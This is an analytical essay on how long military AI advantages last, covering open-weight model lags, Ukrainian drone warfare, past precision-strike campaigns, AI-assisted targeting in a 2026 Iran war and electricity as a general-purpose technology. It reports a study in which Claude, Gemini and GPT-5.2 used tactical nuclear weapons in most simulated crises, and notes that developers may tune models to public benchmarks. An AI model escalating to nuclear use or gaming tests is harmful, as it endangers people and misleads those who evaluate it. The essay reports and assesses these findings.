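Patt told Congress that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Defense One (2024) also reports his estimate that a Ukrainian radio works for about three weeks before it needs reprogramming. He was testifying about the importance of software updates, so he had reason to choose cases of fast adaptation. The JDAM and the GBU-39 show that a weapon can remain useful long after its most effective weeks. Ukrainian officials gave a longer estimate, predicting that weapons that worked in spring 2024 would become much less effective within a year.

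These results may overstate what Russia could do to American forces, which have stronger air power and better electronic countermeasures. But the results show that a lead in guided weapons can shrink quickly even if the enemy never builds an equivalent. Ukraine's military command even asked its allies for old unguided cluster rockets because jamming does not affect them.

### How far behind the copied models are

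AI models are much easier to copy than jet engines. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. The copy works exactly as well as the original because there is no manufacturing step to get wrong. Training the model may have required much tacit knowledge, but someone who has the file does not need to learn any of it.

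Many developers publish the weights of their AI models, so an army or an armed group can download them. Users can reach closed models only through the developer's service. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a lead in general models lasts against everyone else.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well on a standard index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that led the open-weight models in December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177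 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a similar result with its own index. It found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, the tested skill with the most direct military use. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models released in March and April. The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an earlier version, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models it had tested before. Its American counterpart,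 CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Test scores probably make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, knowingly or not, but cannot easily do so when the questions are secret. Epoch also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

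All these estimates fall between about two and ten months, whereas the American lead in long-range strike lasted two decades. The comparison is slightly unfair because the American monopoly was on a complete military system, and a model is only one component of such a system. But guided bombs are also a component, and they took years to spread because countries had to buy or build each one.

The estimates also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score before releasing anything. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes an AI lead of one to three years. None of the measured gaps is that long, so his case depends on a laboratory keeping its best models secret and preventing rivals from stealing them.

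### What a download leaves out

An enemy can obtain a drone's guidance software even more easily than a large model, because every drone carries a copy into enemy territory. If AI-guided drones fail to explode as often as Jajcay's radio-controlled ones did, about one sortie in ten could leave the enemy a guidance module. A manufacturer can, however, encrypt the software.

Russia has also been working on autonomous targeting, and its Lancet drone had it before machine guidance spread through Ukraine's FPV drones. Neither side seems to have had the technology to itself for long. Ukraine's gains in 2025 and 2026 probably came less from having technology Russia lacked than from improving the software quickly and producing it in large numbers, as NORDA Dynamics did.

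Drones have reduced the value of ordinary artillery, but better defences are reducing the value of some drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says that older artillery shells no longer have enough range to keep gun crews outside the area that drones can reach (Petrov, *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*). He also says that Ukraine is intercepting a larger share of Russia's long-range attack drones.

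Combat data is valuable for training vision software, but it goes out of date as camouflage changes. A detector trained on the tanks of 2023 may do badly once crews have covered their vehicles with nets and metal cages. Developers therefore have to keep retraining the software, and they need somebody at the front to collect new images.

Data can leak as well. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia was certainly sharing what it learned about Western weapons with China, and that China was watching the war in any case. A dataset that a country stole or got from an ally could save it considerable time. The country would still need people who could recognise when the data no longer matched the battlefield, and a steady supply of new examples, which is hard to get without fighting a war or having a close partner in one.

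The rest of a working system is even harder to copy. A model cannot help a missile battery that has no radar picture or whose radio link fails under jamming. The American corps that saved so much staff time with Maven had first adjusted its procedures in exercises. Another army could download a comparable model and still lack the reports to put into it and officers who know when to distrust its answers.

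### Months for the model, longer for the organisation

On this evidence, a lead in narrow AI that depends on having a better model should last for months. A country whose models find software flaws half a year before anyone else's can still use that time to repair its own systems or break into an enemy's. But a lead this short can't support a ten-year programme for a new aircraft or missile.

The lead of the best closed models over open-weight ones is short compared with the time armed forces take to adopt software. Suppose one military has the best closed model on the day it comes out, but takes 18 months to test and approve it. Its opponent uses an open-weight model six months behind the frontier and puts it into service in three months. When each model enters service, the first military's is 18 months behind the frontier and its opponent's is nine, so the first military has lost its technical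 lead even though its opponent didn't train a better model.

An advantage that depends on one technique, such as a new radio signal or a new way of recognising tanks, may last from a few weeks to about a year. Its owner can renew it by changing the technique before the enemy catches up, so the side that learns and updates faster has the more durable lead. Sources disagree about whether the United States is that side. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told The Washington Post that many Western arms companies lacked the urgency of their Russian competitors. A Pentagon official replied that fixes had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

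An AI lead built on networks, reliable data and trained staff should last for years, because these made American long-range strike so hard to match. But two decades looks too optimistic. The American monopoly lasted partly because other countries saw little need for the system, and that is no longer true. Russia and Ukraine have been using these tools in a high-stakes war since 2022, and China has spent decades preparing to fight American forces.

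AI may also make the networks easier to build. Much of the work is getting incompatible systems to exchange data, which is largely a programming problem, and general models are already good at programming. If AI agents could do most of that work, a rival might build in a few years what took the United States decades. The agents would not supply satellites or combat experience, or settle quarrels between services like the one that held back Assault Breaker. Current models may not be able to manage such a project alone, since even the best in Epoch's test fell short on open-ended tasks that required broader judgement.

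## Why precise strikes did not always win wars

A country can hold a military lead for two decades and still fail to achieve its war aims. Between 1991 and 2003, the United States fought four large air campaigns with guided weapons. In all four, the enemy was beaten or gave way, but the longer-term results varied widely.

| Campaign | Aim | Enemy | Forces on the ground | Immediate result | Later result |
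|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1991 | Drive Iraq out of Kuwait | Large regular army in open desert | Large coalition army | Iraq left Kuwait | Saddam Hussein kept power in Iraq |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Make Serbian troops leave Kosovo | Regular army, mostly hidden | Local Kosovar fighters | Serbia withdrew after 78 days | Serbian troops stayed out |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | Remove the Taliban and deny al-Qaeda a base | Lightly armed regime forces | Afghan allies with small American teams | The Taliban government fell in about two months | The Taliban retook power in 2021 |
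| Iraq, from 2003 | Overthrow Saddam Hussein | Weakened regular army | Large invasion force | The government fell within weeks | Years of insurgency, then Islamic State |

Four wars are too few to establish a rule, especially since they differ in many ways. But in each war, someone was fighting the enemy on the ground during the bombing, and the American position held up best where the aim was limited and the enemy stopped fighting once it had conceded.

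### What ground forces added

The Afghan campaign shows most clearly why precise bombing works better with troops nearby. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how American aircraft quickly destroyed the Taliban's airfields, radars and anti-aircraft weapons in October 2001. But the Taliban held out for several weeks, Arquilla writes, until the aircraft switched to supporting local Afghan fighters and the American special forces with them. The Taliban then had to gather their troops to stop the local fighters, which made them easy to bomb. If the troops had stayed scattered, the bombers would have found fewer of them, but nobody would have blocked the roads to the cities.

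Kosovo is the strongest example of bombing succeeding without an invasion. President Slobodan Milosevic withdrew his troops, even though Arquilla judges that the bombing barely damaged them because they were so well hidden. Kosovar fighters were active in the province, so this was not purely an air victory. NATO's demand was also modest, since Milosevic could give up Kosovo and remain president.

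The political scientist Robert Pape compared more than 30 bombing campaigns to see which methods of coercion worked. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* summarises his main finding that "denial" (convincing the enemy that its military plan can't succeed) has by far the strongest record. Punishing the population, threatening steadily worse damage and killing leaders have all done less well. Denial fits Kuwait and Afghanistan, where the defenders could no longer hold their ground, better than Kosovo, where the Serbian army could still fight when Milosevic gave in.

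### After the victories

The coalition achieved its stated aim in 1991, but the war left the United States with a commitment that lasted until the 2003 invasion. By mid-1992 it was enforcing two no-fly zones over Iraq. Lissner (2016), in *The Long Shadow of the Gulf War*, argues that these zones put the two countries on a collision course for more than a decade. She also thinks the American preoccupation with Iraq helped Russia and China narrow their military gap with the United States.

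About one in every 2,500 American troops died in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by Malkasian's count. Insurgencies then grew in Iraq and Afghanistan. American forces still had better sensors and weapons, but their enemies now lived among civilians and had no front line or headquarters building to bomb.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded special operations in Iraq, responded with the fastest kill chain of its time. His units used drones and other intelligence to find a suspect, raided or bombed the site, questioned prisoners, searched any computers they found, and used what they learned to choose the next target. Some units carried out several raids in a night. The campaign badly disrupted al-Qaeda in Iraq and killed its leader. The United States used similar methods in Pakistan, where drone strikes rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010.

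Precise strikes did not secure the larger aims of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Islamic State later arose in Iraq and Syria, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan. The campaign against Islamic State went better because Iraqi and Kurdish troops retook and held cities such as Mosul. These troops suffered heavy losses, and the fighting left large parts of Mosul and Raqqa in rubble.

### The "streetfighter" forecast

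Analysts in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had described this kind of opponent before most of these wars. In his assessment, Krepinevich called it a "streetfighter" state, one that could not match American precision strike but would accept a disproportionate amount of punishment to get what it wanted. Watts cites the July 1993 version of the assessment, but the idea was already in the July 1992 version, which CSBA later republished.

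Krepinevich imagined a country with ballistic and cruise missiles, perhaps nuclear weapons, and possibly a "radical theocratic leadership". It would prefer terrorism and subversion to open war. If it had to fight the United States directly, it would try to make the war long and bloody, appeal to world opinion and split any coalition against it. It would try to stop the Americans from using the air and the sea, but would not try to control them itself. Krepinevich also expected weaker states to block coastal waters or straits with mines, and to protect the mines with long-range weapons. He gave the Persian Gulf as an example of a place where minefields could restrict access.

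Krepinevich warned that this was probably a worst case. It required clever leaders, a population wholly committed to the regime, and good coordination during a chaotic war. He had also left out any American response.

He thought this was arguably the most formidable threat the United States would face over the next 10 to 20 years. During that period he was right about the method but mostly wrong about who would use it. The Serbian state gave in under heavy bombing, and the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq fell quickly. The opponents who wore the Americans down were insurgents, though the same assessment separately expected insurgency and terrorism to remain very common. Watts was therefore a little generous in 2013 when he called the forecast prescient.

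The earlier warning had little influence, and most of the Pentagon's war games in the 1990s dealt with an enemy that had precision-strike forces of its own. In 1998, Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, published a similar warning. He expected weaker powers to avoid a decisive battle and instead inflict pain, prolong the war and try to influence American public opinion.

The 2026 war with Iran is a much closer match, though it came 14 years after Krepinevich's 20-year period ended. One major difference is that he expected the street fighter to start the war by attacking a neighbour, but the United States and Israel attacked first.

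### What the bombing of Iran achieved

On 4 March, a few days into the war, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, listed four aims: to destroy Iran's ballistic missiles and missile industry, destroy its navy, stop its allied armed groups from destabilising the region, and guarantee that it could never obtain a nuclear weapon (quoted in the White House's *Operation Epic Fury*, 2026).

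After 38 days of major combat, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a narrower list of aims. Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* quotes him as saying that the president had set three military objectives and that the force had achieved them. The objectives were to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defence industry. Bombing can achieve all three, but the two aims missing from his list, concerning armed groups and nuclear weapons, depend heavily on what Iran chooses to do later.

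On Caine's terms, the campaign has a strong record. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) says they destroyed 150 warships and more than 85 per cent of Iran's defence industry. The Iranian air force, which used to fly 30 to 100 times a day, had stopped flying. Admiral Cooper, the American commander, later put the damage to the defence industry at 90 per cent. In Defence Industry Europe's *CENTCOM commander says Operation Epic Fury severely degraded Iran's military*, he predicts that Iran will not begin to rebuild its navy for five to ten years.

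The side that did the bombing supplied these numbers, but critics of the war accept much of this account. Just Security calls the air campaign tactically impressive and says the United States gained air supremacy with remarkable speed. The fighting since the spring has also been less intense than in the first weeks, as one would expect if Iran had lost most of its missiles, although restraint on both sides could also explain it.

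The missile claim is the weakest. JINSA's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) rates the missile and drone objective "incomplete", even though JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, might be expected to defend the campaign. JINSA objects that officials counted damaged sites and said little about the weapons Iran still had or its ability to make more. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), from FDD's Long War Journal, similarly found that American forces had degraded Iran's core military capabilities but had not fully achieved some of the stated objectives. The damage assessments of 1991 missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme, which is another reason to treat such percentages with care.

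### Where the war stood in December

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him and is, in Just Security's view, at least as hardline. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but neither ended the conflict. President Trump announced another round of strikes on 2 August, and at the end of that month AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported that no way out was in sight.

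By 7 December talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed control of the strait. British maritime authorities had recorded five attacks on tankers in the region since 4 December. Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. When Just Security assessed the campaign in August, nobody outside Iran had verified where its enriched uranium was.

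The American position may be better than this suggests. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports Trump's argument that the blockade is choking Iran's economy, so the United States needs neither a deal nor more strikes. The American military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil out through the strait in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with O'Connor, who wrote a week earlier that only a few tankers were risking the passage. Even if the military's figure is right, those ships needed no escort before the war.

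If Iran gives way in 2027, the war will look more successful than it does now, but much of the credit will belong to the blockade, a much older method than precision strike. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". This now looks too strong, because there is no peace and Iran can't lift the blockade. But Iran is still making demands after months of bombing, as Krepinevich's street fighter would.

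### Speed and scale mistaken for victory

American commanders used AI to help find and process targets, and several critics think its speed misled them. Arquilla (2026), in *In Iran, air power fails America once again*, accepts that AI greatly improved the campaign's "throughput", meaning its scale, scope and tempo. He objects that the Pentagon then judged the war by throughput, such as the rate of attacks and the share of listed targets hit. Meanwhile, an enemy who can think will scatter and disguise what it has left. Iran kept launching small numbers of missiles, sending out drones and laying mines.

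Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, made a point similar to O'Connor's. In his view, militaries use AI targeting systems mainly to produce as many targets as possible, and these systems do not assess whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Arquilla overstates the failure when he writes that air power achieved none of Trump's aims, since it clearly wrecked most of the Iranian navy. Counting ships is necessary to establish whether the navy is gone, but it is a mistake to assume that destroying 90 per cent of a force removes the same share of the problem.

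That assumption is reasonable for a tank division, which can't hold a front with a tenth of its tanks, but not for a strait. If Iran started with 1,000 missiles, drones and mines that could reach the shipping lanes, and bombing destroyed 900, the remaining 100 would still allow an attack every second day for more than six months. Shipowners may stay away after only a few hits, so Iran only needs to keep up a believable threat, without winning a battle. This makes denial, the method with the best record, very hard to apply.

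Faster targeting can even use up an attacker's leverage sooner. As Just Security explains, bombing puts pressure on a government partly through the threat of damage still to come. Planners usually hit the most valuable targets first, so each later strike threatens less. The attack that killed Khamenei used up the greatest threat on the first night, before any bargaining, and showed his successors that their survival was at stake. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

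Speed is still useful when somebody is ready to exploit it. In 2003, early strikes on Iraq's leadership made it easier to attack the Republican Guard while ground troops advanced. In 2026, no operation was ready to take advantage of the confusion in Tehran before it passed.

Arquilla thinks narrow AI helps most when it supports troops and ships in battle, as it does in Ukraine's drones. The Afghan campaign of 2001 supports this view, because bombing became much more effective once it supported forces on the ground.

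### Would better strategic judgement have helped?

One response to the Iran war is that the United States automated the wrong part of the work. Its software found and ranked targets, but deciding whether hitting them would change anything was harder. Under American air doctrine, planners should link the objective to the effect they want, then to the target, and finally to the weapon. A general AI agent might check those links for each of 13,000 targets and then argue the enemy's side.

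In the Second World War, factories in the German town of Schweinfurt made most of the ball bearings for the country's tanks and aircraft. Allied bombers damaged the factories heavily, but the theory behind the raids was wrong because Germany had stockpiles, could buy bearings abroad and could redesign machines to need fewer. Krepinevich hoped in 1992 that commanders could use computer simulations to catch such errors early. They would strike a few targets of one type, compare the effects with the prediction, and only then decide whether to attack the rest.

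Current general models may not be ready for this role. Arquilla cites a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 play 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. Arquilla thinks this supports Roger Penrose's old argument that machines will never have human insight or moral judgement. He wants militaries to use limited AI and governments to restrain the most general AI.

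Payne's results are a good reason to keep the three models tested away from decisions about escalation. They are weak evidence that AI models should never be involved in such decisions, because they cover only those three models, in games where nobody could die. Playing a national leader is also a different task from advising one on how Iran might respond to an attack.

The more serious objection is that the United States already had the judgement it needed. Just Security reports that American military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political leaders rejected the idea. They could have rejected the same warning from a machine, although leaders might find a system with a long record of accurate forecasts harder to dismiss.

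The war's aims also changed. Officials first focused on missiles, the navy and nuclear weapons, while some political leaders hinted at changing the regime. Later, officials put more weight on reopening a strait that had been open when the war began. They could use a planning system to see that these aims require different campaigns, but not to settle which aim was worth a long war to Americans.

Precise strikes also could not give the United States the will to keep fighting. Iran's leaders believe they are fighting for survival, while most Americans have much less at stake. O'Connor reports that domestic support for the war has kept falling, and that even Trump and Vice President JD Vance accept that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections.

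Political choices therefore explain more of the result in Iran than any lack of analysis. Better AI could still affect those choices, sometimes for the worse. Just Security notes that leaders are tempted to use air power on problems it doesn't suit, because it is quick to start and easy to scale up or down. Arquilla suspects that promises about AI helped persuade Trump that bombing alone would work this time, though he offers no direct evidence. If he is right, more capable AI could make it easier to start another war with equally unclear aims.

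## Whether AI resembles a class of weapon or a general-purpose technology

Precision strike consisted of weapons, sensors and networks, so comparisons with AI tend to focus on those. Electricity changed war in many more ways, and most of its effect came through things other than weapons, such as telephones, searchlights and factories. If AI is more like electricity than like a guided bomb, the 1991 Gulf War is a poor guide to the largest changes AI will bring.

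### What makes a technology general-purpose

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, make the fullest case for comparing AI with electricity. They borrow from economics the idea of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving for a long time and has many different uses across many industries. Screws don't qualify, because nearly every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. A general-purpose technology also delivers most of its benefit only after other technologies have changed to suit it.

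A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts gained very little. The large gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work accordingly.

Few military technologies meet this definition. Nuclear fission had enormous effects on strategy but only a few uses. Aircraft engines improved for decades and changed how armies and navies fought, but they mostly do one kind of job. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, and some scholars count aircraft as a general-purpose technology.

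### How electricity changed war

If armed forces adopt a general-purpose technology much as an economy does, its military effects should be broad and slow to arrive. Some should also come indirectly, through more productive industry. Ding and Dafoe test these predictions on electricity.

Electricity had broad military effects. The telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly against France in 1870, and the French used searchlights to watch the Prussian army around Paris. By 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each aim and fire their heavy guns from one central position. British codebreakers read German radio and telegraph messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the First World War.

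Hardly anyone predicted this. Magazines of the period published predictions of electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the Russo-Japanese War, which began that year, Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

Electricity's indirect effect came through mass production. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent by 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war broke out in 1914, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Wartime spending must explain much of that increase, and some economists question how far electrification raised productivity. Still, a factory with cheap power and a motor on every machine could expand much more easily.

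These changes took decades. Engineers built the first practical industrial generators in the 1870s, but American manufacturing did not fully benefit until the 1920s. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers disliked taking orders from land. Submarines spread much faster. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet.

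The present wave of AI began in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if it follows the same timetable as electricity, its most important military effects may not appear until around the 2050s.

That date rests on a single historical case, and they cite some evidence that the wait has shortened with each new technology. Machine vision already steers many Ukrainian drones, and American planners used a language model in the war with Iran. These can fit the theory as early uses, like the searchlights of 1870. But almost any effect before the 2050s could count as an early one, so the theory will be hard to test before then.

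### Which countries gain

Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Before the First World War, Britain had a strong civilian electrical industry and Russia did not. The Russian military tried hard to make up for this by training scientists, funding research and buying more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. Its electric sea mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877.

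The Russian military did much worse where it needed many electricians and a wide range of equipment. Russian firms depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments, and the war cut off those supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Russian operators also lacked the training to encrypt radio messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

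Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the gap on its own. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries' submarines. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones, so general backwardness can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines. Still, it suggests that a country can buy or copy one machine much more easily than it can electrify a whole military.

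For AI, this means a large pool of competent engineers should matter more than a few star researchers, because engineers have to adapt general models to thousands of particular military jobs.

### Narrow AI as an engine

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that even narrow AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a kind of weapon. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) compares it to the internal combustion engine, which is no use on its own but can drive a tank, a lorry or an aircraft. Each narrow AI program does a limited job, but the technique behind it has many uses. The method that labels objects in holiday photographs, for example, can also label vehicles in drone video.

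He also draws a warning from blitzkrieg, since France and Britain had the same kinds of machines as Germany in 1940 but coordinated them less well. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but once both sides did, machine guns and barbed wire produced the stalemate of the First World War.

Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about who benefits from military AI. Horowitz thinks that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. He expects a lasting lead only where the software has no civilian equivalent, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military can own a piece of the technology without using it throughout its forces. On their view, an army that downloads an open-weight model has adopted AI only about as much as an army that bought one generator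 in 1890 had adopted electricity.

Russia built its Lancet drone under sanctions with smuggled Western chips, yet the U.S. Army War College records that it was still in operational use in early 2026. This supports Horowitz, since a country with a weak chip industry got a working AI weapon. But Ding and Dafoe would also expect Russia to succeed with a single application, as it did with sea mines. Their theory would be hard to defend if Russia spread AI through its logistics, maintenance and staff work as successfully as its richer rivals.

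China's armed forces describe AI as the last of three stages of military development. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers linked to the Chinese military. In this literature, "mechanization" supplies modern weapons, "informatization" connects them and collects their data, and "intelligentization" uses AI to manage that data and speed up decisions. This resembles Ding and Dafoe's description of AI as a general-purpose technology. However, most of the articles are about using AI in kill chains, with logistics another frequent subject, and much of the work is aimed at carrying out precision strikes like those of the United States in 1991, but faster.

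The same writers worry about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. Ding and Dafoe would expect these problems to hold a military back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that published articles may differ from what Chinese units do.

### The Gulf War as a return on computing

Precision strike came out of a general-purpose technology, so the distinction between a weapon and a general-purpose technology is less clear than it looks. Ding and Dafoe remark that precision warfare belongs to the military transformation that began with the transistor, the electronic switch used to build computer chips. They don't develop the point, but the Gulf War fits it well.

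The Sparrow missile comes closest to a direct comparison, because its job hardly changed between Vietnam and 1991 while its circuits improved enormously. The vacuum-tube version scored a kill in 9 per cent of attempted shots over Vietnam, and the solid-state version did so in 55 per cent in 1991. Electronics don't account for all of the improvement, because American crews in 1991 also had better radar support and faced a weaker air force.

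Computing was just as important elsewhere in the force. Radar aircraft needed it to separate moving vehicles from the ground, Tomahawks to match the terrain below them with a stored map, and planners to schedule ships. None of these devices could do another's job, but they all depended on electronics that civilian industry had done much to make small, cheap and reliable.

The timing also fits. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, 44 years before the Gulf War. Roughly the same time passed between the first practical generators and the electrically controlled guns of 1914. The match is weak evidence, since choosing a different starting point or war would change it.

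The Soviet Union's experience resembles Russia's before 1914. Soviet officers understood the reconnaissance-strike complex first, but the country's computer industry was too far behind to build one. Ding and Dafoe's theory predicts that result better than a theory that the side with the best ideas about a new weapon wins.

The part about industrial productivity fits less well. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Four years later, computers clearly helped the coalition fight Iraq, though economists still could not find a clear benefit to the whole economy. The coalition fought for 43 days, mostly with weapons it already had, so it hardly mattered how fast its factories could make more. AI could also provide a military advantage before it brings a clear economic benefit, so a government that waits for a productivity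 boom before it worries about military effects might wait too long.

On this reading, the software that steers a drone to its target is a narrow product of AI, just as the Sparrow missile's circuits were a narrow product of electronics. The Gulf War is still good evidence that such products of a general-purpose technology can transform particular military tasks, but it shows their effects at only one point, about four decades after the technology appeared.

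Daniels, writing in 2022, also warned against treating precision strike as the only military revolution, since it belonged to a longer series. He looked for four changes in any such revolution: new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of fighting and new organisations. He found progress with AI on the first two and almost none on the others. That assessment is now out of date for Ukraine, where drones have begun to change both doctrine and force structure. It is more accurate for the American campaign in Iran, where AI mostly sped up a familiar kind of bombing.

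People had to invent each new use of electricity and computing, such as the redesigned factory and the missile seeker, and this accounted for much of the delay in adopting them. A general AI agent could do some of that inventing itself, so AI might not follow these timetables. RAND's *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (2025) compares AI with the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet, but adds that AI may become "an actor in warfighting". If AI can write the software and design the equipment that make it useful, the delay could be much shorter than electricity's, though people would still need time to reorganise an army.

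### Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the wait to shrink to a few years. His *Situational Awareness* (2024) uses the Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. By his account, the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, although an attacker normally needs three to five times as many troops to dislodge a dug-in army. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts the losses at 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

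He stresses that guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors, tank sights and fighters were enough for the coalition, and that none of this technology was "godlike". He then argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. They might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, as if an army went from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore give as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough in a very fast takeoff.

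This argument holds only if technological leads of this size decide wars, general AI would create such a lead, and its owner could put the resulting weapons into service before rivals caught up. The Gulf War is relevant mainly to the first of these claims.

### Do leads of this size decide wars?

The Gulf War shows that an army with much better technology can win with very few casualties, but the coalition had many other advantages, so technology may not have been enough on its own. Biddle's simulations suggest that many more Americans would have died, even with the same weapons, against an army that dug in properly and posted sentries. Marines with tanks from the 1960s did about as well as the Army did with the newest ones.

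Aschenbrenner is also probably wrong to think that the coalition lacked superior numbers. The US Air Force later estimated that the coalition's 795,000 troops outnumbered the Iraqis in the area by more than three to one when the ground offensive began. Many coalition troops were in support units far from the fighting, though, so the ratio at the front is uncertain.

CNAS (2021) argues that American forces are unlikely to regain the lopsided information advantage they had over Iraq in 1991, because China and Russia are too competent to allow it.

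RAND's 2026 report on future warfare offers a way to measure how much quality can achieve. Burdette and his co-authors compare the quality and quantity of weapons with the help of an equation from the First World War, Lanchester's square law. It applies when every aircraft on one side can shoot at every aircraft on the other. A larger force then inflicts losses faster and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so its strength S grows with the square of its number N:

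S = q × N²

Here q is the quality of each aircraft. Germany's Me 262 jet of the Second World War was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51, so three times as many P-51s could match it. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives a modern example from the report, in which 300 robot fighters with the same ninefold advantage meet 950 simpler ones. The better fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the simpler ones have 950², or 902,500, so the simpler ones win with about 300 left.

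They may also cost less. The report estimates that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter, so 202 J-20s cost about as much as 950 robotic fighters.

The RAND team thinks a loss ratio of nine to one is probably close to the best a side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. Aschenbrenner's figures for tank losses in the 1991 Gulf War give a ratio of almost 100 to one, though Iraqi crews had abandoned many of those tanks. If RAND is right about the limit, the Gulf War is a misleading model for a war between the United States and China. Aschenbrenner could answer that the limit is based on wars in which people designed both sides' weapons. He also expects the side with superintelligence to have the larger force, because its robots would build billions of drones.

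Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for his argument. He claims that superintelligence could let its owner find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, then shoot down any surviving missiles. Alex Weisiger, in his essay for Perry World House, finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational leader attempting this, since one surviving warhead could do intolerable damage. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads on separate launchers, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all.

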